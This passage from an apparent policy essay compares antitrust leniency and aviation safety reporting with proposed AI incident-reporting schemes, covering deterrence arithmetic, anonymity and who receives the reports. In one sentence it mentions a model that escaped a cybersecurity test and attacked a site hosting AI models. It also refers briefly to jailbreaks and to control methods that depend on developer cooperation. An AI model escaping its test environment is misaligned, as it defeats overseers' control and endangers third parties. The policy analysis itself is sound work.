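The other two laws are too new to judge. The duty in the 2022 American law depends on a final rule, and the responsible agency missed its October 2025 deadline for issuing one. Many EU countries were late in writing NIS2 into national law. The AI Incident Reporting Act now before Congress uses much the same formula as the 2022 law, which has produced hardly any results.

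### Antitrust

Price-fixers most closely resemble people who must confess in order to report. The companies in a cartel secretly agree on prices, and usually the only people who can prove it are guilty themselves. Under US law a company can be fined $100 million or more, and an executive can go to prison for up to ten years.

Since 1993 the Justice Department has promised not to prosecute the first cartel member that confesses before an investigation begins. The promise extends to the company's employees if they admit their part and cooperate. The company must stop taking part and pay back victims where it can, and it can't have led the cartel or forced others to join. Companies that come second can negotiate a lower fine but not full leniency. A vaguer program, begun in 1978, drew about one application a year. The Department says the clearer promise brought in more than one a month.

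In the 1990s, vitamin producers fixed prices around the world. Rhône-Poulenc, a French company, confessed and escaped prosecution in the United States for the price-fixing itself. In 1999 Hoffmann-La Roche agreed to pay a fine of $500 million and BASF $225 million. Victims could still sue Rhône-Poulenc. Since 2004, a company that has leniency and cooperates with its victims' lawsuits has owed only the damage from its own sales, instead of triple the damage from the whole cartel.

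Promising leniency to people who confess might encourage the crime. Nathan Miller tested this in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009), using the federal cartel cases brought over twenty years. Nobody can count undetected cartels, so he looked at when the known ones were discovered. If leniency helps to expose cartels, discoveries should jump just after 1993, as existing members rush to confess. If it also discourages new cartels, discoveries should then fall below their old level, because fewer remain to find. Miller found this pattern, and his model estimated that leniency raised the detection rate by 62% and lowered the rate at which new cartels formed by 59%.

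The second effect can make success look like failure. In an invented example, 100 cartels exist each year and the authorities catch 10% of them, which makes 10 cases. If the law and its enforcement then work better, so that only 41 cartels exist and the authorities catch 16.2% of them, they bring six or seven cases, about a third fewer than before.

Miller's percentages depend on his model and on a single policy change. Discoveries might also have fallen because cartels became better at hiding. Steffen Brenner's study of the EU's 1996 leniency program found faster investigations but no clear sign that cartels became less stable. Leniency applications fell by more than half between 2015 and 2021, according to OECD figures. Lawyers often blame growing claims from victims, against which leniency gives limited protection, but a fall in the number of cartels would also reduce applications.

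### Protecting a statement and protecting an act

The rule that a person reports if b > (q − p)L covers only the decision to report. The penalty also affects her earlier decision whether to take care. Let g be what she gains by being careless, such as time saved. If she expects to keep quiet afterward, she will take care when the expected penalty, pL, is larger than g.

If the law protects only her statement, she still faces pL for what she did, so she has the same reason to take care. If it protects the act, people who report face no penalty, so they no longer have that reason to be careful.

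Suppose an engineer could save $2,000 worth of work by skipping a safety check, and the penalty for skipping it is $50,000. If the chance of being caught is 2%, her expected penalty is $1,000, so she skips the check whether or not the law would forgive her. Forgiveness doesn't make her less careful in this case, and it may lead her to report. If the chance is 50%, her expected penalty is $25,000, so she does the check. But if the law promised to forgive everyone who reported, she would skip the check and then report it.

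Forgiving an act therefore weakens deterrence least when nobody else would have noticed it. This fits the exclusion of accidents in the American and Danish systems, since a crash attracts investigators anyway. Requiring the mistake to be inadvertent excludes an engineer who breaks a rule planning to confess, as long as the regulator can tell that she planned it. The five-year rule limits how often anyone could try this.

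Leniency for cartels avoids the problem differently, by raising p, the chance of punishment, for everyone who stays silent. Suppose a member of a four-company cartel faces a $100 million fine, and the authorities have a 10% chance of finding the cartel on their own. The expected fine for staying silent is $10 million. If the member also sees a 30% chance that one of the other three will confess first, the chance of punishment rises to 37% and the expected fine to $37 million. This makes joining a cartel much less attractive, even though one member will go free. It works only when several guilty parties share the secret, so it would not work for a pilot flying alone.

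Protecting statements also has a downside when people would have reported anyway. If the law already compels a company to describe its mistakes, and inspectors can check that it does, a new rule keeping those descriptions out of court only takes evidence away from victims and gives the company less reason to prevent harm.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

NASA can keep a pilot who files a report anonymous because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots. Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, so a report that a model escaped a cybersecurity test and attacked a site that hosts AI models would identify OpenAI to almost anyone who followed the news in 2026. The technical details that make a report useful also make its source easier to identify. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts to list what a report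 on an attack against an AI agent should contain, including the agent's tools, permissions, memory and records of each step it took. An engineer at a rival company could often work out from these whose agent it was.

Removing names would help individuals more. Thousands of people test chatbots, and many may find the same jailbreak, so a report without the tester's name, account and exact prompts might not lead back to her. She could report through an independent body and keep a NASA-style stamped receipt, to show only if the company found her in its logs and threatened to close her account. The company would have to agree in advance to honor the receipt.

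Commercial rivalry also makes AI companies less willing than airlines to share. Airlines use the same airports and often the same aircraft, and a crash frightens every airline's passengers. Even so, the aviation organizations that agreed to support ASRS in 1976 first made the FAA remove airlines' names and aircraft makes and models from the database. An AI database without developer and model names might satisfy the companies, but an engineer reading it could not tell whether her own product had a reported flaw. The coordination center proposed for flaws that affect several developers could avoid this problem if companies trusted it not to leak the names.

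Deliberate conduct is harder to protect. The FAA's waiver covers only inadvertent violations, and a jailbreak is deliberate by definition, so an AI rule copied from aviation would exclude the tester it was meant to help, as well as the scammer who came across a bank customer's details. Testers need a rule based on good faith. For the scammer, the nearest model is antitrust leniency, which does forgive deliberate wrongdoing, but a cartel member earns it by giving evidence against other criminals. The scammer can offer only a flaw, which he found while committing fraud by choice. A company might reasonably keep his account open in exchange for his report, but a prosecutor would have less reason to forgive him.

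The aviation rules fit AI engineers better, since most of their errors are probably honest. GAIN Working Group E recommends asking whether a colleague with similar training would have acted differently in the same situation. If not, blame serves no purpose. That test relies on shared training and written procedures, which pilots have. AI engineers often work on systems for which nobody has yet settled what normal care requires, and a whole team may have the same bad habit.

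It also matters who receives the reports. ASRS, which costs about $3 million a year, worked once it belonged to an agency that could not punish anyone. In the EU, as Pustozerova and colleagues explain, providers of high-risk AI systems report to national market authorities, while developers of the most powerful general-purpose models report to the AI Office. These bodies are part of the enforcement system, so developers who report to them are in the same position as pilots who reported to the FAA in 1975. The White House advice of November 2026 has a similar weakness, because it asks agencies to be lenient with reports they receive themselves.

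Bommasani and colleagues suggest that existing regulators could act on the risks that a reporting system for AI uncovered. A neutral body could still receive the reports first. NASA has passed reports of aviation hazards to the FAA for fifty years without revealing who made them. No American or European body yet has that role for AI, and a new one would have to earn companies' trust before they told it anything serious.

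Even a trusted recipient would struggle to find out who was staying silent. Radar records two aircraft flying too close together whether or not the controller reports it, but an AI developer usually holds the only complete record of what its model did. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty technical methods for monitoring and controlling AI models in use. Commercial technology already exists for fifteen of them, but they are dependable only when the company running the model cooperates. With p so low, immunity alone gives a developer little reason to report a near miss.

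A reporting scheme for AI would need a measure of how much people use the systems. Danish officials knew how many flights crossed their airspace, so they could have noticed if reports were rising only because traffic was. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) attempts something similar for driverless cars, which is possible because California makes companies that test them disclose collisions and miles driven. The public incident database it compares with those records held only 75 driverless-car incidents from more than ten years, and the average delay before a report was 170 days. No comparable usage figures exist for chatbots or agents. If a government granted immunity and reports doubled, the cause might be that twice as many people were using the models. Requiring developers to disclose monthly totals of conversations and agent tasks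 would show whether that was the cause.
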